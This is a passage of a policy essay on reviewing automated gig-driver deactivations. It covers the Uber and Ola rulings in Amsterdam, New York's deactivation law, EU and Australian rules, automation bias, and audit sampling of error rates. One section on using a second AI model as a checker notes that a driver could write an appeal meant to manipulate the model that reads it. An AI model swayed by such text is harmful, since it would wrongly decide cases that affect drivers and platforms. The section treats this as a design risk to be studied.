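
Suppose a platform closes a driver's account without asking who was driving, and the driver loses £20,000. If the reviewer finds a 70% chance that a proper inquiry would still have led to closure, the driver gets 30% of the loss, or £6,000. If the driver was also a quarter to blame because they lent a cousin the password, the award falls to £4,500.

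The reduction is reasonable, since a guilty driver shouldn't receive two years' earnings because the platform skipped a phone call. But it could reward platforms for poor review. If a platform's staff approve 99% of the software's recommendations after a glance, the platform could cite that figure as evidence that a human would almost certainly have closed this account too. Whoever reviews the closure should instead estimate what a competent person would have done after reading the records and hearing the driver. When the mistake was in the data, rerunning the saved model with the correct data would help. A corrected score of 22 against a threshold of 40 would suggest that the platform would never have looked at the driver.

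The reduction also works badly if it can reach 100%. A platform that expects to pay nothing whenever the driver was probably guilty has little reason to hold hearings, so innocent drivers lose the chance to be cleared. A small fixed payment to drivers who were denied a hearing would deal with this, much like the month's pay that French workers can get for a vague dismissal letter.

### Why two signatures were not enough

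Uber's procedure looked quite good on paper. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains why the lower court accepted it in 2021. A specialised team investigated each fraud signal, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to BDK Advokati, internal protocols also required staff to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

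On appeal in 2023, the judges wanted evidence of what these people had done. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that supported the drivers' cases, says the staff worked remotely from an office in Kraków. It quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the staff had. Two people who read the same flag and file are likely to make the same mistake, so a second reviewer's agreement added little.

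The court was right to focus on how staff influenced the result, because a platform can easily write a protocol, and only people at the platform know whether anyone follows it.

One of the three linked rulings was against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how Ola calculated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles and allocated trips. The case did not concern closed accounts. WageIndicator notes that the court ordered Ola to provide the data and rejected PDF files as a machine-readable format. The format matters because an outsider who wants to recalculate a score needs data that a program can use.

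The Uber drivers won their case but did not immediately get the information they had asked for. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October, which imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not complied. A reviewer therefore needs a way to make the platform obey, such as a daily penalty that starts automatically.

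### What people do with a recommendation

Under European data protection guidance quoted in Adams-Prassl's *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. This is a sensible minimum, but someone can meet it and still follow the software every time.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how easily that happens. They asked 528 people to choose candidates from résumés for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups to different degrees. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the system favoured a group, people did too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed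 its bias. Participants were free to ignore the system, and their careers didn't depend on agreeing with it.

Better software may make this worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Those with the better system were less accurate than those with the weaker one, because they put in less effort and more readily accepted its choice. Both experiments concern hiring, and someone reviewing a closed account after a complaint has more reason to be suspicious than someone sorting résumés. But a platform whose detector is right most of the time should expect its reviewers to stop looking for its mistakes.

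Adams-Prassl doubts that the law should require a human in every automated decision. He cites what the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that combining a human and a machine will produce the strengths of both, when it sometimes produces the weaknesses of both. He would prefer rules for particular settings, possibly including a ban on automating dismissals. He also puts more weight on people "after the loop", who hear challenges to individual decisions.

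A reviewer who comes in after a complaint has a great advantage over the person who signs off, because the driver has said what is wrong and so given the reviewer somewhere to look that the software didn't suggest. But the reviewer needs four things to use the driver's account.

Reviewers need to be independent of the fraud team, because if their manager also answers for fraud losses, every reopened account looks like a cost. They need the record itself, including the trip logs, login data and outcomes of similar cases, not just the score and a summary. They also need the power to reopen the account without the fraud team's permission.

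They also need enough time, which is easy to check. The detector described earlier flagged 293 drivers. One person spending half an hour on each file would need about four weeks. Spending two minutes on each would take under ten hours, but two minutes is too short to read six trips, check a login history and phone the driver.

A reviewer who sees a "high fraud risk" score before opening the file will tend to read the file as confirming that score, so the platform could hide it until the reviewer has written down what happened on each trip.

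A low reversal rate on its own doesn't show that the decisions were right. If reviewers reopen 1% of closed accounts, the detector may be making few errors or the reviewers may be missing them. Airport security services have a similar problem because real weapons in luggage are rare, so they add fake ones to the X-ray images and count how many their staff catch. A platform could likewise put files with known errors into the review queue. If staff approve a closure based on somebody else's trips, their approval of real cases is very weak evidence that those closures were correct.

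Some complaint processes don't review the decision at all. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a study of 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles, describes a distinction other researchers have drawn between an appeal and recourse. An appeal can correct a decision based on faulty data, whereas recourse, in the narrow sense, is only information about what to change to get a better answer, on the assumption that the original decision was right. The message "lower your cancellation rate and reapply in six months" is recourse, and it doesn't help a driver who was blamed for someone else's cancellations.

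Lyons and colleagues also cite a survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Myers West. Many of the 230 who appealed had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions or never replied. The submissions mostly treated challenges to algorithmic decisions as needing the same processes as challenges to human ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but an algorithm's mistakes are more likely than a manager's to repeat automatically.

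### Asking another model

If human reviewers are slow and tend to defer, a platform might use a second AI system to check the first. A language model can read every closure file without tiring, including those nobody appeals. It can compare a driver's six trips with thousands of others and identify drivers with the same record who kept their accounts. The platform could also give it a specific job, such as making the best case for reopening each account.

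What it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 198 innocent drivers. Suppose a second model wrongly confirms fraud for 10% of innocent drivers. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it will confirm about 20 of the 198 and clear the rest. But if the cases that fool the detector also tend to fool the second model, it might confirm half of them, or 99 drivers. The second model would be just as accurate on innocent drivers in general and far less useful as a check:

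innocent drivers still excluded = 198 × chance that the second model errs when the first has erred

The platform could then say that two AI systems had independently confirmed the fraud. Those 99 drivers would be worse off than with no second check, because a human reviewer would find it harder to believe them.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the second model from another supplier is therefore sensible but doesn't make its errors independent of the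 first's, and better models won't necessarily remove the problem.

A simpler limit is that the models share the same data. If a faulty phone recorded the car on the wrong street, every model that reads the location record will place it there. A second model could notice that the car apparently crossed a river without a bridge, but it can't ring the passenger or find out about a cousin unless someone gives it the means to ask. A dishonest driver can also write an appeal designed to manipulate the model that reads it.

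The safest arrangement lets the second model help the driver but not reject an appeal. It would get the file without the detector's score and could send an account back for human review. It could perhaps reopen an account itself when the amount at stake is small and the error is plain. Some guilty drivers would get a second hearing they didn't deserve, but each needless review would take only half an hour of somebody's time. The platform should test the second model with the same planted errors as its staff, paying most attention to its results on the cases the first model got wrong.

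### What it takes to reinstate someone in a model

When a tribunal orders an employer to take back a foreman, everyone at the warehouse knows he was cleared. A driver who wins an appeal against an automated deactivation, however, may get the account back and lose it again within days, because the same detector runs on the same data and flags the driver again. Reinstatement therefore has to stop that data from triggering the same flag, as well as restore the account.

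Suppose a fault in one version of the app shows some cars 300 metres from their actual location. The detector then classifies their drivers as not moving towards their passengers. One driver appeals with dashcam footage and wins.

The reviewer should at least order the outcome reversed, which restores this driver's account and lost earnings. But reversal does not fix anything that caused the mistake.

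Correcting the data means marking the six location records as wrong. The platform must also remove what it derived from them, such as the fraud flag, the two warnings and any note in a risk profile. If it has used the case to train a later model, it must change the label in the training data from "fraud" to "not fraud". One corrected label among millions will hardly alter the model, so this does more for the accuracy of the record than for the driver. The platform must also send the correction to any other company that received the flag. In the Uber ruling, the court noted that fraud allegations could affect a driver's taxi licence, and that Uber had told one driver it might notify the police.

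The better order would require the platform to ignore location data from that version of the app and judge the driver on the remaining data. The platform might prefer to exempt the driver from the detector, which would stop the false flags but also let the driver cheat freely.

Changing the rule for everyone goes beyond what most dismissal cases do. An arbitrator who finds a work rule unreasonable can refuse to enforce it against one worker, and the employer will probably stop using it, since the next arbitrator may rule the same way. But the foreman's colleagues don't get their old jobs back because he won. A platform can search for every closure that relied on the same faulty software version, which may take an engineer an afternoon. A reviewer should be able to order that search and require the platform to decide those cases again, including those of drivers who never appealed. Whoever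 oversees the whole system should look for errors that nobody has challenged.

The order should depend on what went wrong. A software fault affects everyone in the same way, so one driver's evidence can be enough to reopen the whole group's cases. A mistake about who was driving affects only that account. A complaint that the threshold is too low falls in between. Raising it from 40 to 50 would reinstate many innocent drivers and some who cheat. Passengers and other drivers could not take part in a hearing about one account. A reviewer who sees the same complaint repeatedly should report it to a regulator and keep deciding individual cases on what each driver did.

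Correcting one result sometimes changes others, as the Houston school district said of its teachers' scores. This also happens in a ranking, where moving one driver up moves another down. The reviewer can still order the platform not to use the wrong score against the person who challenged it, and can award money for the work already lost.

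## What current laws require when software dismisses or excludes someone

A reviewer can reopen a driver's account only if a law or contract gives the driver a claim to it. New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 comes closest to applying just cause to drivers, but it is currently unenforceable because a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to take effect. Most other laws on automated decisions entitle people to an explanation or a review, but leave the decision maker free to choose its reasons.

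### Who the New York law would protect

New York's city council passed the measure, then called Int. 276, by 40 votes to 7 on 18 December 2025 (PoliticsNY, *City Council approves ‘unfair deactivations’ safeguards for rideshare drivers, delivery workers*, 2025). Then-mayor Eric Adams vetoed it. The council overrode the veto in late January by 46 votes to 5 (Khafagy, *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*, 2026). The law covers "high-volume" ride services, which in practice means Uber and Lyft.

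The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) explains the law and proposes detailed rules for applying it. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the administrative code* (2026), known as A10101, is a separate bill that would add very similar provisions to the same part of the city's code. Its wording is a good but inexact guide to the city's law.

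Under A10101, after a 30-day probation period, a platform could deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or because another law required it. Just cause means egregious misconduct, failure to do the job satisfactorily, or other misconduct that is "demonstrably and materially harmful" to the platform's legitimate business interests. The probation period is much shorter than the six months that new British employees will face.

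A suspension would count as a deactivation once it had lasted 72 hours, or once several suspensions added up to 168 hours within a year. A platform could freeze an account for a 48-hour weekend while it read the trip logs, but a fourth such freeze within a year would bring the total to 192 hours and count as a deactivation.

A platform could use the economic ground only if its business records showed a fall in sales or profit in the previous quarter, or if it was ending its driving service in the city. It would have to give 120 days' notice, dismiss the newest drivers first, and offer dismissed drivers their accounts back before taking on anyone new. Under A10101's wording, a platform apparently couldn't use this ground to replace drivers with driverless cars while its sales and profits held up.

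### How a reviewer would judge just cause

A10101 lists seven factors for a reviewer to weigh. Five come almost directly from Daugherty: whether the driver knew the rule and the consequences, whether the rule is reasonably related to a safe and efficient service, whether the platform applied it consistently, whether the platform investigated fairly, and whether deactivation is a reasonable response given the driver's record and any mitigating facts.

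The list adds whether the platform trained the driver properly and whether the driver actually broke the rule. Neither Daugherty's list nor Burchell's test includes the second question. A New York platform that investigated carefully but accused the wrong driver could still lose.

It is less clear how much freedom the platform would have in choosing the penalty. "Reasonable response" is close to the phrase British tribunals use when they defer to employers, and the department says that each platform still has discretion over its standards of conduct. An arbitrator could defer to the platform for those reasons, but would also have to consider whether the rule itself was reasonable, so an unreasonable rule such as a ban on green cars should still fail.

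In ordinary cases, the platform would have to warn the driver before closing the account, following a written policy of progressive discipline that it had already given the driver. Under A10101, it couldn't rely on a warning more than a year old.

Platforms don't have to use progressive discipline for egregious misconduct, which the department's proposed rules seem to define more broadly than the law does. A10101 defines it as unlawful discrimination or conduct that poses an imminent danger to other people, and its examples of dangerous conduct are violence, threats, sexual harassment and sexual assault. The department would read "imminent danger" to include financial harm, and so cover theft and fraud. A driver who dishonestly took a few dollars in cancellation fees might then be in the same category as one who assaulted a passenger, and the platform wouldn't have to warn the driver first.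 Platforms could avoid progressive discipline for almost any conduct that cost somebody money.

Perhaps the department wanted to answer the complaint that the law would keep dangerous people on the road. It didn't need this definition for that, because the law already lets a platform act without advance notice in cases of account sharing or repeated fraud.

### What the driver would receive

The platform would ordinarily have to give 14 days' notice before closing the account. It could skip the notice for egregious misconduct, account sharing and repeated fraud, and the proposed rules add drivers who pose an unreasonable safety risk. The driver accused of taking six cancellation fees would probably fall under repeated fraud and get no advance notice. That driver could first mention the cousin only after the account had closed, whereas Loudermill's right to answer applies before dismissal.

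The proposed rules would require the platform to send a final notice with "precise and detailed reasons" within five days of any closure. If the reasons concern a particular incident, the notice would have to give the place, the trip date, the start and end times, a specific description of what the driver did, and the substance of any customer complaint. It would also have to name the rule the driver broke.

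The driver would receive a packet of evidence with the notice. It would include:

- records relevant to the just-cause factors, with copies of every earlier notice
- passengers' comments, ratings and complaints, with dates but without names, if the closure concerned passengers or the quality of the driver's work
- data on braking, speed and so on, if the closure concerned driving
- the number of other drivers whom the platform deactivated for similar conduct, and the number it only disciplined
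- the driver's weekly earnings for the previous three years

The figures on other drivers are the most unusual item. A worker who suspects uneven treatment normally has to find comparable colleagues and persuade a court to order the employer to hand over their files. Here the driver would learn at once that the platform had, say, closed 40 accounts for this conduct and given 300 other drivers only a warning. The figures would be anonymous, so they couldn't show whether those 300 had better records, but the driver's representative could use them to decide what to ask next. The earnings table gives both sides the same starting point for calculating back pay.

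The proposed rules would also let a platform withhold a document that would reveal confidential fraud detection techniques, if blacking out parts of it wasn't feasible. The platform would have to list each withheld document with its type, date, author and general subject. It could also black out parts of a notice to protect these techniques, but an arbitrator or court could demand the missing text and decide whether the driver should see it.

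This is a reasonable answer to Uber's argument in Amsterdam. Even if the rule that picked out six trips is a secret, Uber can tell the driver which trips they were, and the driver needs to know that more than the rule.

The platform would have to log every change to a driver's access, with the time and the reason, and keep for three years the evidence it considered. The proposed rules don't clearly require it to keep the model that produced a score, so the model might no longer exist when a reviewer wanted to rerun it with a different address.

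### Proof, and reasons added later

Under A10101, the platform would have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Khafagy confirms that the city's law puts the burden of proof on the companies.

A10101 also bars whoever decides the case from considering any reason the platform left out of its notice. The department's proposals are much looser and would let the platform revise the notice several times. The final notice could add reasons that weren't in the advance notice, including things the platform had learned since. The platform could amend the final notice if the investigation was still going on, and again within 15 days of the driver starting an informal appeal, or within five days of a later deadline the two sides had agreed on.

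French employers also get fifteen days, but only to clarify a reason they have already given. A New York platform could add a new reason after reading the driver's defence. Suppose our driver appeals, saying that a cousin was using the account. The platform checks its login records, finds that the driver had lent the cousin the password, and adds account sharing to the notice. The platform has used the driver's best defence to find a second accusation, and the law requires no advance notice for account sharing.

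If the cousin took the phone without asking, the platform would have no case for account sharing, which A10101 defines as permitting someone else to use the account. The driver would be wise to say in the first message that the cousin took the phone without permission.

Letting an employer correct a notice early avoids a second set of proceedings. But if the platform discovered a reason only after the closure, a new notice and pay up to that point, as in McKennon's case, would be fairer.

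### Getting the account back

A driver could start with an informal appeal to the platform, which would have 15 days to settle it. The department thinks these appeals will catch mistakes, software errors and false reports. After that, the driver could complain to the department or bring a private claim, but not both at once over the same facts.

Private claims would rarely reach a judge. Uber's and Lyft's contracts both have arbitration clauses, and the department accepts that the law doesn't override them, so it expects "virtually all private actions" to go to the arbitrators that the companies have selected. This is still better than the arbitration that Amazon's Flex drivers described, because the arbitrator would have to apply just cause. The proposed rules also void any agreement in which a driver gives up the law's protection in advance.

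The department would have to bring cases before the city's administrative tribunal because it can't decide them itself. A10101 requires it to investigate complaints only if its resources permit.

A driver who won would get the account back, with back pay. Under A10101, back pay would start from the driver's average daily earnings on the app over a comparable period, and the department's rules would count tips. The reviewer could then subtract any earnings from other work beyond what the driver would have earned from it anyway. Suppose a driver made $900 a week on the app and $100 a week from other work before the closure, then $400 a week from other work afterward. The reviewer could subtract the extra $300, leaving $600 a week, or $6,000 for ten weeks.

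If the platform had alleged egregious misconduct and couldn't substantiate it, the first 15 days would not count, and the same driver would get about $4,700. That rule protects a platform that acts quickly on a report of assault. But because the department reads egregious misconduct broadly, platforms could also save about two weeks' pay by describing an ordinary accusation about money as a serious one.

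The platform would face a much smaller penalty for a defective notice. If it had a good reason and corrected the notice before the hearing, the driver would not be reinstated, and the department could seek $500. Under this rule, the ruling in favor of the shop in Reims against the head of the meat counter would have stood.

The proposed rules also cover retaliation through ratings, which reinstatement orders usually miss. If trip offers depend on a driver's rating, lowering it because the driver used the law would count as retaliation, even if the driver never sees the rating. Each reduction would be a separate violation. Someone would still have to establish why the rating fell, which for a learned model could mean running it again without the complaint in the driver's file.

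### Old closures

Drivers whom a platform had deactivated since July 2019 could also ask for their accounts back. The platform would have 30 days to reopen the account, put the driver on a waiting list if it wasn't taking on new drivers, or explain why the deactivation was justified. The driver could not claim back pay.

Accounts differ on when platforms must take drivers back. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, reported that they might have to do so solely because the drivers had received no notice. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes a narrower duty, under which a platform can refuse if it had a good reason at the time. A10101 takes the same approach and, for old cases, drops the questions about training and progressive discipline.

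The burden of proof could decide many of these cases, though it doesn't decide most dismissal disputes. If a platform deleted its trip logs in 2021, it can't prove what a driver did in 2020, and it would have to readmit honest and dishonest drivers alike. The proposed rules soften this by requiring the reviewer to consider whether the platform deleted the records as a matter of routine, but they don't specify how much that should count.

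### Why the law is not in force

Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026, arguing that the law violated their rights to due process and free speech. They also argued that it would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some whom passengers had accused of sexual misconduct. On 21 July Judge Gregory Woods blocked the law until the court decides the case.

The ruling rested on the part of the US Constitution that restricts laws impairing existing contracts. Woods thought the law was likely to severely impair the companies' contracts with drivers (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft*, 2026). A city can sometimes justify such an impairment by pointing to a broad public interest, but Woods doubted that New York could, because he thought the law "protects a narrow class of drivers".

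Deactivation is fairly rare. Uber told Khafagy's publication that it had permanently removed fewer than 2% of its drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety. Any dismissal law directly helps only the few people who are dismissed, but it also lets other drivers refuse an unsafe trip or complain about their pay with less fear of losing their accounts. If rarity meant that a just-cause law didn't serve the public interest, a city could pass one only where unfair dismissal was already common.

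The decision is preliminary. Unions and workers' groups have asked the federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. The block was still in place on 6 November, so the extension of just cause to New York's drivers, which PERI counts among recent gains, has been enacted but is not currently in effect.

The companion law for delivery workers may have the same outcome. The council passed it as Int. 1332, by 40 votes to 8, on the same day as the drivers' bill. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop the law, Local Law 34, from taking effect in January 2027. The companies say it interferes with their business judgment about who may use their apps.

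Disclosure is again one of their main objections. Uber repeats its Amsterdam argument about cheats. Instacart says that even "limited detail" can let a worker identify the customer who complained. Instacart's worry is the stronger one, because a grocery shopper may have visited only a few homes that day and knows the addresses, so removing the customer's name wouldn't help much. For ride drivers, the department's proposed rules would let a platform black out details that identify a passenger if it reasonably believes the driver will harm that passenger, and would let an arbitrator check. A similar rule for grocery shoppers would seem to answer most of Instacart's objection.

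Lebowitz also gives the companies' own figures. In the past year, Instacart deactivated about 5% of its roughly 12,000 New York workers, or around 600 people, and Amazon deactivated about 2.9% of 73,400, or around 2,100. Supporters of the law argue that it matters to everyone on the street, because couriers who fear deactivation ride dangerously to finish more orders. If the city can support that claim with evidence, it may be able to offer the court a broader public interest than it could in the drivers' case.

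### Seattle and Australia

Seattle has had a deactivation law for app workers since January 2025. Uber and Instacart tried to stop it too, but the *Order Denying Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let it take effect. The rulings in Seattle and New York don't necessarily conflict, because Seattle's rules are more modest.

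Australia has gone furthest in treating deactivation like dismissal. Since February 2025, platform workers who have worked regularly through an app for six months can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, to overturn an unfair deactivation. They don't have to be employees. The Commission must consider whether the platform had a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, which is nearly the language of Convention 158. It must also consider whether the platform followed a government code under which platforms normally tell workers what they object to and let them respond. If the worker wins, the Commission can order the platform to reopen the account and make up lost pay.

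### European data protection law

The Amsterdam drivers had no law like Australia's and relied on the GDPR. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

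The word "solely" lets companies avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy and saying that the decision was the bank's.

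In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made the decision. The same problem might arise when a platform buys fraud scores from a supplier. The court didn't say how strongly the lender must rely on the score. A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a certain figure is plainly covered, but one that treats the score as one of six factors may not be.

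In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues found.

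The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally allowed companies to withhold information to protect trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. New York's proposed rules would give an arbitrator a similar role.

These requirements can produce quite a good explanation without ensuring that the reason itself is good. The GDPR requires accurate data and lawful and fair processing, and people can contest a decision, but it has no equivalent of the list in Convention 158. If Uber explained clearly that it had closed an account because the driver's neighbours often cheated, the driver would have to argue that this was unfair processing or discrimination. Under a just-cause rule, Uber would have to show what the driver had done.

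### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems used to end working relationships or assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

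This answers Metikoš's objection to the Amsterdam rulings. But the Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover Uber's ERAF, which has dozens of fraud rules. The right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and it doesn't include a new right to have the decision changed.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the kind used in employment and credit. The proposal would delay the sections that define and regulate those systems, but not Article 86. A right to have a high-risk system explained is hard to use before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply, so both dates matter to anyone relying on the article.

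### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive is closer to dismissal law because it deals specifically with closing accounts. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to overrule it. The platform may not punish them for doing so, which helps protect a fraud team member whose manager doesn't like accounts being reopened.

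The platform must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect if an automated system made or supported the decision. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, properly supported written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, and may have to change the system or stop using it. Few dismissal laws require an employer to correct the cause of a mistake as well as its effect on one person.

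These rules extend to many self-employed workers. But the directive doesn't generally require the reason to be good. If national law lets a platform end a self-employed driver's contract for any lawful reason, the driver may get a prompt and precise explanation that gives a poor reason. The platform also doesn't generally have to prove its reason, though the burden of proof can shift to it when a worker presents facts suggesting that it closed their account to punish them for using their rights under the directive.

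Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Most missed the deadline, although counts differ. A directive binds governments, so a driver in a country that hasn't acted generally can't sue a private company for breaking it and has to rely on the GDPR or existing national law.

### The new international convention

The ILO's Convention 193 takes a similar approach for the countries that ratify it. Platform workers must receive a written explanation and a review when an automated system deactivates their account. Unlike Convention 158, Convention 193 doesn't require a valid reason for the deactivation.

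It does refer to "unlawful grounds", and how well it protects drivers depends on what those include. On a narrow reading, they are only the reasons a country specifically forbids, such as race or union membership, which would give drivers about as much protection as American at-will employees have now. Valerio De Stefano, a labour law scholar, favours a broader reading. There is a fair argument for a broader reading, because if a country's law already requires a valid reason for dismissal, closing an account without such a reason is unlawful. That argument helps least in countries where self-employed drivers have no protection against dismissal.

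### American lenders and Californian employers

For decades, American law has required lenders to provide reasons for rejecting credit applications. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must normally notify a rejected applicant within 30 days. It must either give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, so a lender can't lawfully give the credit equivalent of "your fraud score was 41" as its only reason.

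Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt figure, might therefore receive a notice citing "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would at least tell her where to look. If the mistake came from her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute it with the credit agency. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete or correct anything it can't verify, so in effect it bears the burden of proof on the disputed entry.

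A deletion doesn't get her the mortgage, because the bank has no duty to reconsider and she may have to apply again. If the bank itself miscalculated her income, the credit agency can't help. The bank may also refuse her for a poor reason, as long as it isn't discriminatory. Still, these notices show that American companies can give individual reasons for automated decisions on a very large scale.

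California's legislature tried to bring something similar to the workplace in 2025. It passed SB 7, which would have prevented employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced another bill, SB 947, in 2026.

### The driver's case under four laws

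Suppose a platform closes a driver's account over six cancellation fees, and the driver replies that a cousin was driving. For the table, suppose also that the driver qualifies under each law, the New York law is in force with the department's proposed rules, and the driver's country has implemented the Platform Work Directive.

| Demand | New York City's Local Law 52 | Australia's deactivation law | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
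|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good reason | Required. Taking the fees would count, and so would lending the cousin the account if the platform adds that in time. | Required. It must be valid and concern the driver's capacity or conduct. | No general requirement, but the data must be accurate and the processing lawful and fair. | No general requirement, but a human must take the decision. |
| A statement of it | The six trips, with times and places, and the rule broken, within five days of closure. | Normally before closure, with a chance to answer. | On request, how the software used the driver's data, with a copy of the data. | In writing, by the day the closure takes effect. |
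| Proof | The platform must show that its accusation is more likely true than not. | The Commission considers whether the reason was valid. | The platform must show that it followed the regulation, not that the driver cheated. | No general burden on the platform, except where the facts suggest retaliation. |
| Outside review | Usually an arbitrator, otherwise a court or the city's tribunal. | The Fair Work Commission. | A data protection authority or a court, mainly on how the platform used the data. | A national court or similar body. The driver can also ask the platform for an internal review. |
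| A remedy | The account and back pay. | The account and lost pay. | Human reconsideration, compensation for harm, and sometimes a court order reopening the account. | Correction within two weeks, or compensation, if the closure infringed the driver's rights. |

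## Justifying a whole system to a regulator or overseer

Under each of those four laws, a review usually begins only when the driver objects. Many people never object, because they don't know they can, don't have time, or assume the computer was right. Anyone responsible for the whole system therefore needs another way to find its mistakes.

### What complaints miss

Suppose a platform's software makes a million decisions about drivers in a year, such as whether to block an account or withhold a fee, and 1% of them are wrong. If 5% of the wronged drivers complain and 40% of those win, the number of mistakes the platform corrects is:

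1,000,000 × 1% × 5% × 40% = 200

The other 9,800 decisions stand. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary a lot. At the 60% success rate of British benefit appeals, the platform would correct 300. Better reviewers could correct at most 500, because only 500 drivers complained. The complaint rate may also be lower than 5%. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on HealthCare.gov denied in 2023. Many of those denials were presumably correct, so the appeal rate among patients who were wrongly denied could be higher.

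An auditor could instead pick 1,000 of the million decisions at random and investigate each one. If the error rate were 1%, the auditor would expect to find about ten mistakes. From ten mistakes, the auditor could estimate with 95% confidence that the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. That range is wide, but it amounts to 5,000 to 18,000 mistakes a year, far more than the 200 a manager would know of by counting only successful complaints.

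To find out what happened, the auditor has to read the trip records and phone the driver. At half an hour per file, one person would need about three months. Auditors also make mistakes, which matter more when real errors are rare. An auditor who wrongly faulted 1% of the 990 correct decisions would report about twenty errors instead of ten, doubling the estimated error rate.

On its own, the audit corrects only ten decisions, far fewer than the complaints do. It is more useful for showing what the ten have in common. If seven involve the same faulty version of the app, thousands of decisions based on that version could be corrected.

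### What only the totals show

Complaints can also give the wrong idea of who is suffering. Suppose 800,000 of the decisions concern drivers who are fluent in the platform's language and 200,000 concern drivers who are not.

| | Fluent drivers | Less fluent drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 6,000 (0.75%) | 4,000 (2%) |
| Complaints from wronged drivers | 420 (7% of those wronged) | 80 (2% of those wronged) |
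| Complaints per 10,000 decisions | 5.25 | 4 |

The software is wrong about less fluent drivers nearly three times as often, yet they complain less per decision. A manager who looked only at complaints would think the platform treated less fluent drivers slightly better. The auditor should sample each group separately, because a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 200 less fluent drivers and perhaps four mistakes about them, too few to establish the difference. With 2,000 files from each group, the auditor would expect 15 mistakes about fluent drivers and 40 about the others, a gap that would seldom arise by chance.

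A bad threshold is similarly hard to see from one case. Suppose a platform closes drivers' accounts at a fraud score of 40. An auditor investigates 100 accounts with scores of 40 to 49, 100 with scores of 50 to 59, and 100 with higher scores, and finds fraud in 35, 70 and 90 of them, respectively. Most drivers in the lowest group are innocent, so the threshold is too low. A driver who scored 44 might prove their own innocence but would know nothing about the other 99, and the reviewer might treat the case as an unlucky exception.

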